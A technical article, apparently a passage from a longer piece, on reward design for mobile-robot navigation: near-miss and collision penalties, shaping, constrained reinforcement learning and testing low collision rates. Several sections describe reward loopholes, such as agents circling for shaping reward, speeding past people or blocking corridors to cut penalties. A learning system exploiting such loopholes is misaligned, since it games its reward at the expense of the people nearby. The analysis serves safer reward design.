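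$$\tau = \frac{c}{-b + \sqrt{b^2 - ac}}, \qquad a = \lVert\Delta\mathbf{v}\rVert^2,\quad b = \Delta\mathbf{p}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{v},\quad c = \lVert\Delta\mathbf{p}\rVert^2 - R^2$$

If τ is negative, or the square root has no real value, the two won't collide on their present courses. Otherwise, a reward can subtract, say, 1/τ whenever τ falls below a threshold. The penalty is 0.5 points at two seconds and 2 points at half a second.

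Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision over distance because a short time to collision always requires an immediate response, while a small gap may be harmless. That seems right for cars in lanes but less convincing for people on foot, who can turn round without warning, and a worker 15 centimetres from a moving robot has no room to turn.

The exact calculation also doesn't count near misses. Malmir and colleagues use a more cautious estimate, the remaining gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. For example, a person four metres ahead and one metre to the side, approaching at a relative speed of 2 metres per second, will pass with 35 centimetres to spare if the combined radii are 65 centimetres. The exact calculation predicts no collision, but the cautious estimate is 1.8 seconds, below the 2.5 seconds at which the penalty in *TASC* begins.

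Malmir and colleagues retrained their robot without the time-to-collision feature, using four training runs per variant, and its success rate fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. The feature is part of both the robot's observations and its reward, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward alone.

### Testing the reward by itself

Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the reward. Their near-miss term surrounds each simulated pedestrian with a penalty zone that stretches in the direction the pedestrian is moving relative to the robot. Ahead of the pedestrian, and before some trimming at the edges, it is

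$$R = -A \exp\left(-c\left[\frac{x^2}{(v+1)^{1.8}} + (v+1)^{0.2}\,y^2\right]\right)$$

where v is the relative speed, x the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. At a relative speed of 3 metres per second, the zone reaches about three and a half times as far ahead as it does when nothing moves, and slightly less far to the sides.

The researchers took four existing methods for crowd navigation and trained each one twice, once with the usual 20-centimetre penalty and once with the new term. Training took place in a simulator with five pedestrians, some of whom failed to notice the robot. They then tested every policy on 500 cases at each of four crowd sizes. Success meant reaching the goal within the time limit. The table gives results for the smallest and largest crowds, with the distance reward first and the relative-velocity reward second:

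| Method | Success, 5 people | Success, 20 people | Average minimum time to collision, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 89% → 90% | 32% → 34% | 3.60 → 4.31 s |
| LSTM-RL | 99% → 97% | 34% → 42% | 2.84 → 2.74 s |
| SARL | 98% → 99% | 44% → 59% | 3.29 → 3.80 s |
| SOADRL | 88% → 92% | 34% → 25% | 3.64 → 4.32 s |

The new reward had the higher success rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons. With 500 cases, chance could easily produce differences of one or two points, but not SARL's 15-point gain. Oddly, LSTM-RL reached its goal more often in large crowds but with slightly less time to spare.

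With 20 people, SOADRL kept a longer time to collision but succeeded less often. It may have stayed back from the crowd and run out of time, which counts as failure. Maddumage and colleagues instead suspected that the cause was SOADRL's separate input for static obstacles, which had gone unused during training in open space. After further training with obstacles, the new reward did better with 5, 10 and 15 people but was still behind with 20, at 37 per cent against 40.

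Chen and colleagues tested a stronger version of the time-to-collision penalty on robots avoiding one another. They borrowed a formula from research on pedestrians, in which the urge to avoid someone rises steeply as contact gets nearer:

$$U = k\,\tau^{-m}\,e^{-\tau/\tau_H}$$

Here k and m set the strength and steepness, and τ_H is the horizon beyond which a possible collision hardly counts. From the way U changes with position they calculate an avoidance force F for each neighbour. The reward subtracts the size of the combined force, plus a penalty for departing from the preferred velocity towards the goal:

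$$r = -\alpha\,\Bigl\lVert \sum_j \mathbf{F}_j \Bigr\rVert - \beta\,k_g\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{pref}} - \mathbf{v} \rVert$$

In simulation, 8 or 12 robots of three types swapped places across a circle, crossed one another's paths or drove between random points. Each scenario ran 50 times, and the new method succeeded every time. RL-RVO, the best of three competing methods, succeeded in 92 per cent of runs in the random scenario. The new method was also the fastest in every scenario. With 12 robots in the circle, it took 17.8 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 for RL-RVO.

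With no failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The new method has its own network design, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the network. Chen and colleagues also ran the policy on four real robots, but the only figures they give from that test are for computing time. They leave avoiding people to future work.

### Progress bonuses and driving in circles

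The progress term, unlike the others, is there only to guide an untrained robot towards an arrival bonus it might otherwise never find. This is a form of reward shaping, and shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward when heading towards the goal and lost none when heading away.

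*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), illustrates the problem with a numerical example. Each step loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, for a net gain of 1. An agent that repeats these two steps for long enough scores more than one that goes to the goal.

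*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk* (2023) gives its robot 1 point whenever it gets closer to its goal and another whenever it turns more towards the goal. It also subtracts 2 points at every step, so that the robot can't build up reward by going back and forth near the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a more general solution. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be minus the distance to the packing station. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

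$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the step forward still earns 3 points, but the step back now loses 3. The round trip scores −2, exactly as it would without shaping. Over a whole episode nearly everything cancels in the same way:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

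Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but affects how quickly the robot finds it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that this shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the critic's initial predictions. A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of the remaining return. For the tote robot, that might be 10 points minus 0.1 for each second the rest of the trip should take.

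Potential-based shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the best policy under the designer's original reward. If that reward counts only speed, shaping will preserve a best policy that runs into people. A plain progress bonus gives accidental protection against crashes, because a robot that crashes loses the points for the rest of the trip. Potential-based shaping removes that protection. If the potential is zero at every ending, the crash itself earns the robot those points, so crashing and arriving receive the same total from shaping. The designer then needs to add a collision penalty or arrival bonus to distinguish the two.

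*Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* uses a reward that gives partial credit for progress even when the episode ends in a collision. This helps the robot learn from failed attempts, but it also means the robot is penalized less for hitting someone near the goal than for hitting them at the start.

A near-miss penalty meant to keep the robot farther from people has to change the best policy, so it can't have the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves that policy unchanged. If a designer turned the penalty into a potential Φ that fell as the robot approached a person, the robot would lose points on the way in and regain them on the way out, apart from a small effect of discounting. Passing at five centimetres would then score about the same as passing at a metre.

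### Exploiting the near-miss term

If a robot is penalised for each step it spends close to a person, it can reduce the total penalty by moving faster. Under the usual formula, the penalty at a gap of 10 centimetres is 0.05 points per step. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and drives two metres alongside a person at that distance loses 1 point at 1 metre per second and half a point at 2 metres per second. Using time to collision offers little protection in this case, since the gap hardly closes while the robot is alongside.

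Many near-miss terms, including those of Malmir and colleagues and Maddumage and colleagues, count only the nearest or most threatened person. Once the robot is close to one worker, it can come equally close to a second without any extra penalty. Chen and colleagues add up the forces from all neighbours, but forces from opposite directions cancel, so a robot with two neighbours closing in equally from the left and right could receive no penalty.

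Combining terms can also create a loophole. The reward in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives 4 points per metre of progress and deducts the same amount for retreating. When someone is within 25 centimetres, a near-miss penalty replaces the progress term, so retreating there loses no progress points. If the robot advances 10 centimetres in open space, then drifts back the same distance with a person 24 centimetres away, it gains 0.4 points and loses 0.1 for being close and 0.05 for two steps of time. It returns to its starting point with a net gain of 0.25 points. The formula permits this, though there is no report of a robot doing it, and it would require a person to be standing in the right place.

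A robot's sensors limit how well it can avoid near misses. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) points out that most mobile robots with 2D laser scanners carry them 10 to 20 centimetres above the floor. At that height the laser hits the shin and misses the shoe, which sticks out 20 to 30 centimetres in front of the ankle. A robot that keeps 20 centimetres from the shin may therefore still run over someone's toes.

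The right distance also depends on what people are doing. *SocNavGym* (2023) criticises distance penalties for ignoring the social situation and replaces them with a model that draws on people's opinions. Other designers penalise driving against the flow of pedestrians or cutting between people who are interacting.

A robot can avoid most near misses by standing still, even in the middle of a corridor. If the simulated pedestrians stop or turn back rather than squeeze past, nobody comes within the threshold and no gap is closing, so the robot incurs only the time penalty. Suppose that moving through the group would incur 3 points in near-miss penalties. At a time penalty of 0.1 points per second, the robot scores better by blocking the corridor for up to 30 seconds. Vaglio and colleagues deliberately reward their robot for *yielding*, which means stopping and waiting when someone is close.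 That is polite in an open hall, but in a narrow passage the waiting robot may block the only way through.

Malmir and colleagues tried to prevent such standstills by giving timeouts and collisions the same penalty, −50 points. In 30,000 simulated test episodes, their robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent of episodes at every crowd size. It hit a pedestrian in 4.5 per cent with five people in the room and 17.4 per cent with ten. Under this reward, a robot that expects to run out of time would be penalised no more for hitting someone as it pushed through the crowd.

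## How large the collision penalty should be

Take the tote robot's reward from earlier, 10 points for a delivery minus 0.1 for every second of the trip. Declining the job scores 0. A fast policy takes 60 seconds and collides once in 1,000 trips, while a careful one takes 80 seconds and collides once in 10,000. If a collision subtracts P points and the robot then finishes its trip as usual, the average return per trip is

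$$\text{fast: } 4 - \frac{P}{1{,}000} \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } 2 - \frac{P}{10{,}000}$$

| Collision penalty P | Fast policy | Careful policy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.99 | 2.00 | Fast |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.90 | Fast |
| 2,222 | 1.78 | 1.78 | Fast and careful tie |
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 1.60 | Careful |
| 20,000 | −16.00 | 0.00 | Careful and declining tie |
| 30,000 | −26.00 | −1.00 | Decline the job |

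A collision penalty of 10 points, equal to the delivery bonus, makes almost no difference here. The careful policy loses 2 points per trip by taking longer and avoids an average of 0.0009 collisions per trip, so it scores higher only if the penalty is more than 2 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,222 points. With a 10-point penalty, it would score higher only if driving slowly cut the collision risk by more than 20 percentage points.

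At 0.1 points per second, 2,222 points equals about six hours of one robot's time. If an hour of robot time is worth $10, the careful policy scores better once a collision costs more than about $62, and the robot shouldn't run at all once the average collision costs more than about $556.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights for combining time with injuries. They note that US agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, using a "value of statistical life". The Department of Transportation set this value at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, a 1-in-10,000 chance that a collision kills somebody adds $1,160 to the collision's cost. The example robot collides once in 10,000 trips and makes less than six cents on each,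 so this added cost alone would keep it parked, which seems the right result.

### Working backwards from a penalty

Knox and colleagues also describe a way to find out how much collision risk an existing reward function tolerates. It compares three outcomes: a trip that ends in a crash halfway, a robot that stays parked, and a trip that succeeds. If trips succeed with probability p and otherwise crash, driving and staying parked score the same when

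$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the return of the whole trip. The risk 1 − p at which this holds is the reward function's *indifference point*. Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{parked})}$$

With a collision penalty of 100, the fast policy scores 4 for a successful trip. A crash after 30 seconds scores −103, because the robot also loses 3 points for time and gets no delivery reward. It takes about 26 successful trips (103 ÷ 4) to make up for one crash, so a robot that crashes once for every 27 successful trips still scores better than one that never leaves its dock.

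The researchers gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Nine gave enough detail to calculate returns. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with human driving. They took the rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the highest rate, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even under the strictest reward function, a car that crashed nearly 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

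The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the audit is weak evidence of what developers use now. One paper is about a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards. The calculation also leaves out discounting, although rewards were discounted during training in nearly all the papers.

Some of the pedestrian-avoiding robots described earlier do poorly on the same test. *CrowdMove* gives 2.5 points per metre of progress and deducts 15 for a collision, so on a forty-metre trip, a robot that crashes halfway scores about 35 points and one that stays parked scores 0. The usual crowd-navigation reward, with 1 point for arriving and −0.25 for a collision, has an indifference point of 80 per cent. Ignoring discounting and the near-miss penalty, a robot that hits something on four trips out of five averages the same score as one that stays parked.

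Low penalties have continued to appear in driving research. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 10 points for arriving and deducts 5 for a collision. A vehicle that crashes twice for every arrival therefore breaks even, even before counting the extra points for progress and speed. Abouelazm and colleagues cite the audit in their 2024 review, but still list a framework for validating rewards as future work. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts reward terms by purpose, such as safety or comfort, to help researchers choose among them. But researchers can't tell from a list of terms whether a penalty is too small, because that depends on the values of the other terms.

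### Robots that learn to stand still

A practical argument for small penalties is that large ones can stop a robot from learning to drive at all. Suppose the example robot starts training with a penalty of 5,000 and hits something on every second trip. Its average return is 4 − 2,500, or −2,496, while staying parked scores 0. Driving scores better than parking only when the robot collides less than once in 1,250 trips, but a parked robot gets no practice. Some of the fixed wall penalties in Gran Turismo had the same effect.

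Designers sometimes respond by penalizing the robot for waiting. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 0.1 from the reward at every step to keep the car from standing still. A small bonus for every step without a collision, one of the terms in the 2025 review, encourages waiting because a parked car also receives it.

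Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a waiting penalty becomes dangerous if the collision penalty is small, because a car stuck behind an obstacle may lose fewer points by crashing into it than by waiting. At 0.1 points per second, the delivery robot would have to wait 100 seconds to lose as many points as it would from a collision penalty of 10, and more than six hours to match a penalty of 2,222.

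Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy penalty can trap a policy in this way, but rather than setting a low penalty, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. In a warehouse, that might mean teaching the network to copy the existing hand-written controller before reinforcement learning begins.

They also suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it gradually to its true value. In the example, a robot on 60-second trips gains from driving only while the penalty is below 4 divided by its collision rate. That limit is 8 points when the robot collides on every second trip, 80 at one collision in 20 trips, and 800 at one in 200. The careful policy becomes the better choice only when the penalty passes 2,222, and by then the robot must be colliding less than once in about 556 trips or it will stop driving. Because the low penalties are temporary, the best policy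 at the end of training is also the best under the true reward.

Knox and colleagues didn't test either suggestion. They listed as future work an experiment to show that a robot can learn from a reward that passes their checks. (Constrained methods let the learning algorithm adjust the weight itself in order to meet a stated limit on harm.)

The penalty can also vary with the situation. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Adaptive Reward Optimization Method for Robot Navigation*, multiply it by a score for how risky the surroundings are:

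$$r_{\text{col}} = -10 \sum_i v_i \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here v is each visible pedestrian's speed, d is their distance from the robot, and σ, set to 8 in the main experiments, controls how quickly the risk falls with distance. With one person walking at 1 metre per second three metres away, the collision penalty is about 9 points. With five such people, it is about 47 points, while the reward for reaching the goal is 10.

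He and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated test cases with 20 pedestrians. On the network that did best, the new reward raised the success rate from 93 to 97 per cent and cut the share of time the robot spent in people's space from 4.7 to 2.9 per cent, but trips took 12.9 per cent longer. With 30 pedestrians, success rose from 75 to 82 per cent, so the heavier penalties made the robot slower without making it freeze. On a simpler network, success rose from 79 to 92 per cent, but the robot spent more of its time too close to people. All the training used one fixed random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

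The formula also gives no penalty for hitting a person when everyone in view is standing still, because a person with a speed of zero adds nothing to the penalty. This matters in warehouses, where people at packing stations stand still for much of the day. The tests would hardly have exposed the problem, since the simulated pedestrians walked at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second.

### Tuning by trial and error

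Few designers seem to calculate a penalty. They pick numbers, train a policy, watch what it does and change the numbers. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards described some version of this. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

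In the example, a penalty of 5,000 suits a trained robot but is too high for one that has just started learning. The robot stays still, so the engineer lowers the penalty to 500. The robot now drives, which looks like an improvement. But with a penalty of 500 the fast policy scores 3.5 and the careful one 1.95, so further training will favour the fast policy, which collides ten times as often.

Booth and colleagues studied a related problem they call *reward overfitting*, in which a reward gives better results than some alternative with one learning set-up but worse results across a wider range of set-ups. They tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations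 of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers compared 5,196 such reward functions while varying the discount factor, the learning rate (how far each update changes the agent's estimates) and the learning algorithm. Some rewards that did very well in one set-up did badly in another. Rankings of the rewards by the true score of the agents trained on them were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

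They then asked 30 experts to design a reward for the same task and choose an algorithm. Sixty-eight per cent overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings and, more worryingly, 53 per cent wrote a reward whose best policy wasn't the one they wanted. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was by itself, but the algorithm adds the rewards up over time. For example, a seemingly sensible reward of a few points for drinking lets the agent keep collecting points by standing at the water all day.

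The study used a grid world with four reward values, which is much simpler than a warehouse robot's task, and did not involve collisions. Still, a real reward has more terms and its effects are harder to predict, so there is little reason to expect experts to do better with one. The overfitting result is also a problem for any firm that changes its training software, because a collision penalty tuned for the old algorithm may not produce the same driving with the new one.

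Knox and colleagues think it is reasonable to adjust shaping terms this way, because these exist only to help learning. They also think a designer may change the main reward after a robot's behavior reveals a missing or badly measured outcome. Neither reason applies to lowering the collision penalty because the robot won't move, since injuries are still as harmful as before.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to automate part of the correction. A designer writes a reward, and the software trains a policy on it. A person then compares that policy's trips with those of a trusted reference policy and says which are better. A network uses these answers to learn a correction that is added to the original reward. Where the original reward ranked two trips wrongly, the method tends to lower the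 bad trip's reward instead of raising the good one's.

On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons in these experiments came from a formula, however, and not from people. The formula gives the probability that someone prefers one trip to another as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

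where Δ is the difference in return. This makes it a poor tool for setting the size of a collision penalty. With a difference of 10 points, the probability is already 99.995 per cent. People who compare single trips can easily establish that a collision is bad, but their answers will hardly distinguish a penalty of 100 from one of 10,000. For that they would have to compare risks, as in the indifference test.

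### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do the trial and error faster than people. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's code and asked it to write several reward functions. The software trained a policy on each one, scored the policies on the task and sent the results back to GPT-4 for another round. GPT-4 later chose which physical properties of the simulator to randomise.

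The scores measured only task performance, and a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors, so the search tends to discard rewards with safety terms. To counter this, the researchers added a safety instruction to the prompt. For a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second, they specified a steady torso, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits.

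They then ran the policies on a real robot on a five-metre track:

| Reward | Simulator randomised? | Real speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instruction | No | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | No | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4, safety instruction | Yes (average of 16 versions) | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| Written by people | Yes (settings chosen by people) | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

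Neither policy in the first two rows trained with randomised physics, so comparing them shows the effect of the safety instruction. On real hardware, the robot couldn't walk at all without the instruction but covered most of the track with it. However, "safety" here means moving steadily and avoiding strain on the motors. The experiment involved no people or obstacles, so it doesn't show that a language model can choose a sensible penalty for hitting someone.

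In another task, where the robot balanced on a yoga ball, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to keep the safety terms small and to scale any penalty on motor torque by about 0.00001, so people supplied one of the weights even though the system was automated.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, included collisions, although only in a video game. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 picked the best agent by comparing their driving in pairs, using video and driving data. A researcher then wrote comments on the winner for the next round.

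The finished agents raced against 19 of the game's own drivers. Each had to stay within limits for time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track. The researchers took these limits from the worst results among five versions of GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, whose reward experts had refined over a long period. They ran the whole process ten times in each of three forms:

| Process | Agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
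|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the person reduced the number of acceptable agents from ten to three, and the researchers think this was probably because the agents made too much contact and drove off the track too much. The models they used are no longer current, so newer ones might do better alone. The limits also allow as much contact as the roughest GT Sophy made, so an agent can stay within them without avoiding contact.

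Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also took the rewards that GPT-4o had written and adjusted only the weights of their terms to match the model's best reward. The adjusted rewards agreed with the best one almost perfectly, so the model had been writing much the same terms each time with different weights. The researchers had taken no special care over how it chose the weights, and they describe that choice as an open problem.

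### How many trips without a collision

To compare the fast and careful policies, or to show that a penalty has worked, somebody has to measure very low collision rates. If a robot collides with probability p on each trip, the chance of n trips in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trips that a robot colliding at that rate would manage such a run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

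$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For one collision in 1,000 trips, this gives 2,995. The table adds how long the test would take one robot making 80-second trips without a break:

| Claimed rate | Trips needed with no collision | Time for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.8 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 28 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 7.6 years |

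A fleet of 100 robots could complete the last test in about a month if they all ran the same policy. If one collision happens during a test, the tester needs about 4,700 trips instead of 2,995 to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

A good robot can fail these tests by chance. The careful policy, which collides once in 10,000 trips, has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision in 2,995 trips. The shorter a collision-free run is, the higher the true collision rate could still be. In He and colleagues' easiest setting, with ten pedestrians, their robot succeeded in all 500 cases. That is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 170, which is far worse than even the fast policy's rate in the example.

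Comparing the average returns of two policies takes even more trips, because a large penalty makes the return very noisy. With a penalty of 5,000, the careful policy scores 2.5 points more per trip than the fast one on average. This lead comes entirely from the rare trips that lose 5,000 points, since the fast policy scores 2 points more on trips without a collision, which are most trips. A tester would need roughly 18,000 trips with each policy before the expected difference was twice its standard error. The same noise affects a learning algorithm that works from samples of trips.

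These figures are valid only if the trips are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Three thousand trips down an empty aisle at night are weak evidence of how often the robot will collide during a busy shift, and simulated trips measure only the collision rate in the simulator.

Trial-and-error tuning can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose an engineer adjusts the reward and retrains the policy after each collision, stopping when a version completes 2,995 test trips without one. If every version still collides once in 1,000 trips on average, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 51 per cent. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the policy and the length of the final test in advance, and by reporting the failed tests along with the successful one.

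## Safety limits as constraints instead of penalties

A designer who uses a collision penalty chooses the size of the penalty and finds out afterwards how often the robot collides. With a constraint, the designer chooses the collision rate, and the training software looks for the penalty that produces it.

This requires a separate count of harm. After each action, the robot receives a reward and also a *safety cost*, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a learning problem with both signals and a limit d on the cost:

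$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total safety cost. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, so the tote robot could have a strict limit on hitting people and a looser one on brushing against racks.

Suppose the warehouse accepts one collision in 5,000 trips, so d is 0.0002 collisions per trip. The fast policy from the earlier example earns 4 points per trip before any collision penalty but collides once in 1,000 trips, which is five times the limit. The careful policy earns 2 points and collides once in 10,000 trips, which is half the limit.

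A limit in collisions per trip needs an undiscounted cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) discounts safety costs in the same way as rewards, which is a common choice. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99, a collision thirty seconds into the trip adds only 0.05 to the total, so a limit of 0.0002 would allow about 20 times as many collisions at that point as the designer intended.

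### Finding the penalty during training

The usual method combines the return and the limit into one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number λ is the *multiplier*. Suppose somebody picks λ to make L as small as possible for a given policy. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without end. If the policy meets the limit, λ = 0 gives the smallest L, which is just the return. The best policy within the limit is therefore the solution to

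$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it can be dropped. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise J_R − λJ_C, the return with a penalty of λ points for each collision.

Training then repeats a loop. The software improves the policy using the current λ as the collision penalty. It runs the new policy for a batch of trips and measures the safety cost, Ĵ_C. Finally, it raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

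$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

The step size η controls how far λ moves each time. The table follows the tote robot with η set to 1,000,000. For simplicity, the robot switches completely to whichever policy scores better in each round, and that policy's collision rate is measured exactly.

| Round | Multiplier λ | Better policy | Collisions per trip | Change in λ |
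|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.001 | +800 |
| 2 | 800 | Fast | 0.001 | +800 |
| 3 | 1,600 | Fast | 0.001 | +800 |
| 4 | 2,400 | Careful | 0.0001 | −100 |
| 5 | 2,300 | Careful | 0.0001 | −100 |
| 6 | 2,200 | Fast | 0.001 | +800 |
| 7 to 14 | 3,000 down to 2,300 | Careful | 0.0001 | −100 each |
| 15 | 2,200 | Fast | 0.001 | +800 |

From round 6, the pattern repeats every nine rounds, with one fast round and eight careful ones. With a smaller step size, the multiplier would settle close to 2,222, the penalty at which the two policies tie.

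Real measurements are much noisier. In a batch of 1,000 trips, the fast policy has about a 37 per cent chance of having no collisions. When that happens, λ falls by 200 even though the policy's true collision rate is five times the limit.

### A limit on the average trip

The best solution in this example uses the fast policy on one trip in nine and the careful policy on the other eight:

$$\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

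This mixture earns 2.22 points per trip, compared with 2 for the careful policy alone. A random choice is an odd way to run a robot, but constrained problems often call for one. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, cite a standard result: if any policy can meet the limit, there is an optimal one that depends only on the current state, though it may pick its actions at random. (A real robot could also drive at speeds in between.)

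The limit therefore holds on average, not on every trip. Every ninth trip carries five times the permitted risk, and those trips cause five-ninths of all collisions. A policy could also concentrate the risk in one place, for example by driving fast through the aisle where people are hardest to see and carefully everywhere else. To prevent this, the designer could give that aisle its own cost and limit.

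In the table's loop, only the average over many rounds meets the limit exactly. An engineer who stops after round 15 and installs the latest policy therefore gets one that collides once in 1,000 trips. Neural networks change more gradually than the policies in the table, but the policy from the last round can still exceed the limit.

When the cost is an amount, such as seconds spent too close to people, a limit on its average is weaker still. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, warn that roughly half of all trips may then exceed the limit. They use a *chance constraint* instead, which sets a minimum probability that the robot stays safe at every step over some period:

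$$\Pr(\text{safe at steps } 1, 2, \dots, N) \ge 1 - \delta$$

On nearly every trip, the tote robot's cost is 1 if it collides and 0 if it doesn't, so limiting its average cost is practically the same as limiting its collision probability.

### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier in the table rises by 800 at a time but falls by only 100. This imbalance can be far worse early in training. If an untrained robot crashes on half its trips in the first round, the multiplier jumps to 499,800. At any value above 20,000, the robot scores better by declining every job, so it parks. A collision rate can't go below zero, so the multiplier can fall by at most 200 per round. The robot therefore stays parked for about 2,400 rounds.

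Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing training to a feedback controller. Let Δ be the gap between the required probability of staying safe and the measured one. The Lagrangian method uses *integral control*, which sets λ from the sum of all past gaps. The sum keeps growing until the gap closes, and by then it may be much too large. *Proportional control* sets λ in proportion to the latest gap. It responds immediately, but the penalty disappears as soon as the policy is safe enough. The policy stays short of the target if λ responds weakly to the gap, and swings back and forth if λ responds strongly.

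Their method adds the two together, with I for the running sum and K_P and K_I as fixed weights:

$$\lambda = K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I$$

To limit overshoot, it also reduces large gaps in the sum or leaves them out. In the main simulation, a gap of more than 20 percentage points adds nothing, and a gap of 5 to 20 points adds only 30 per cent of its size.

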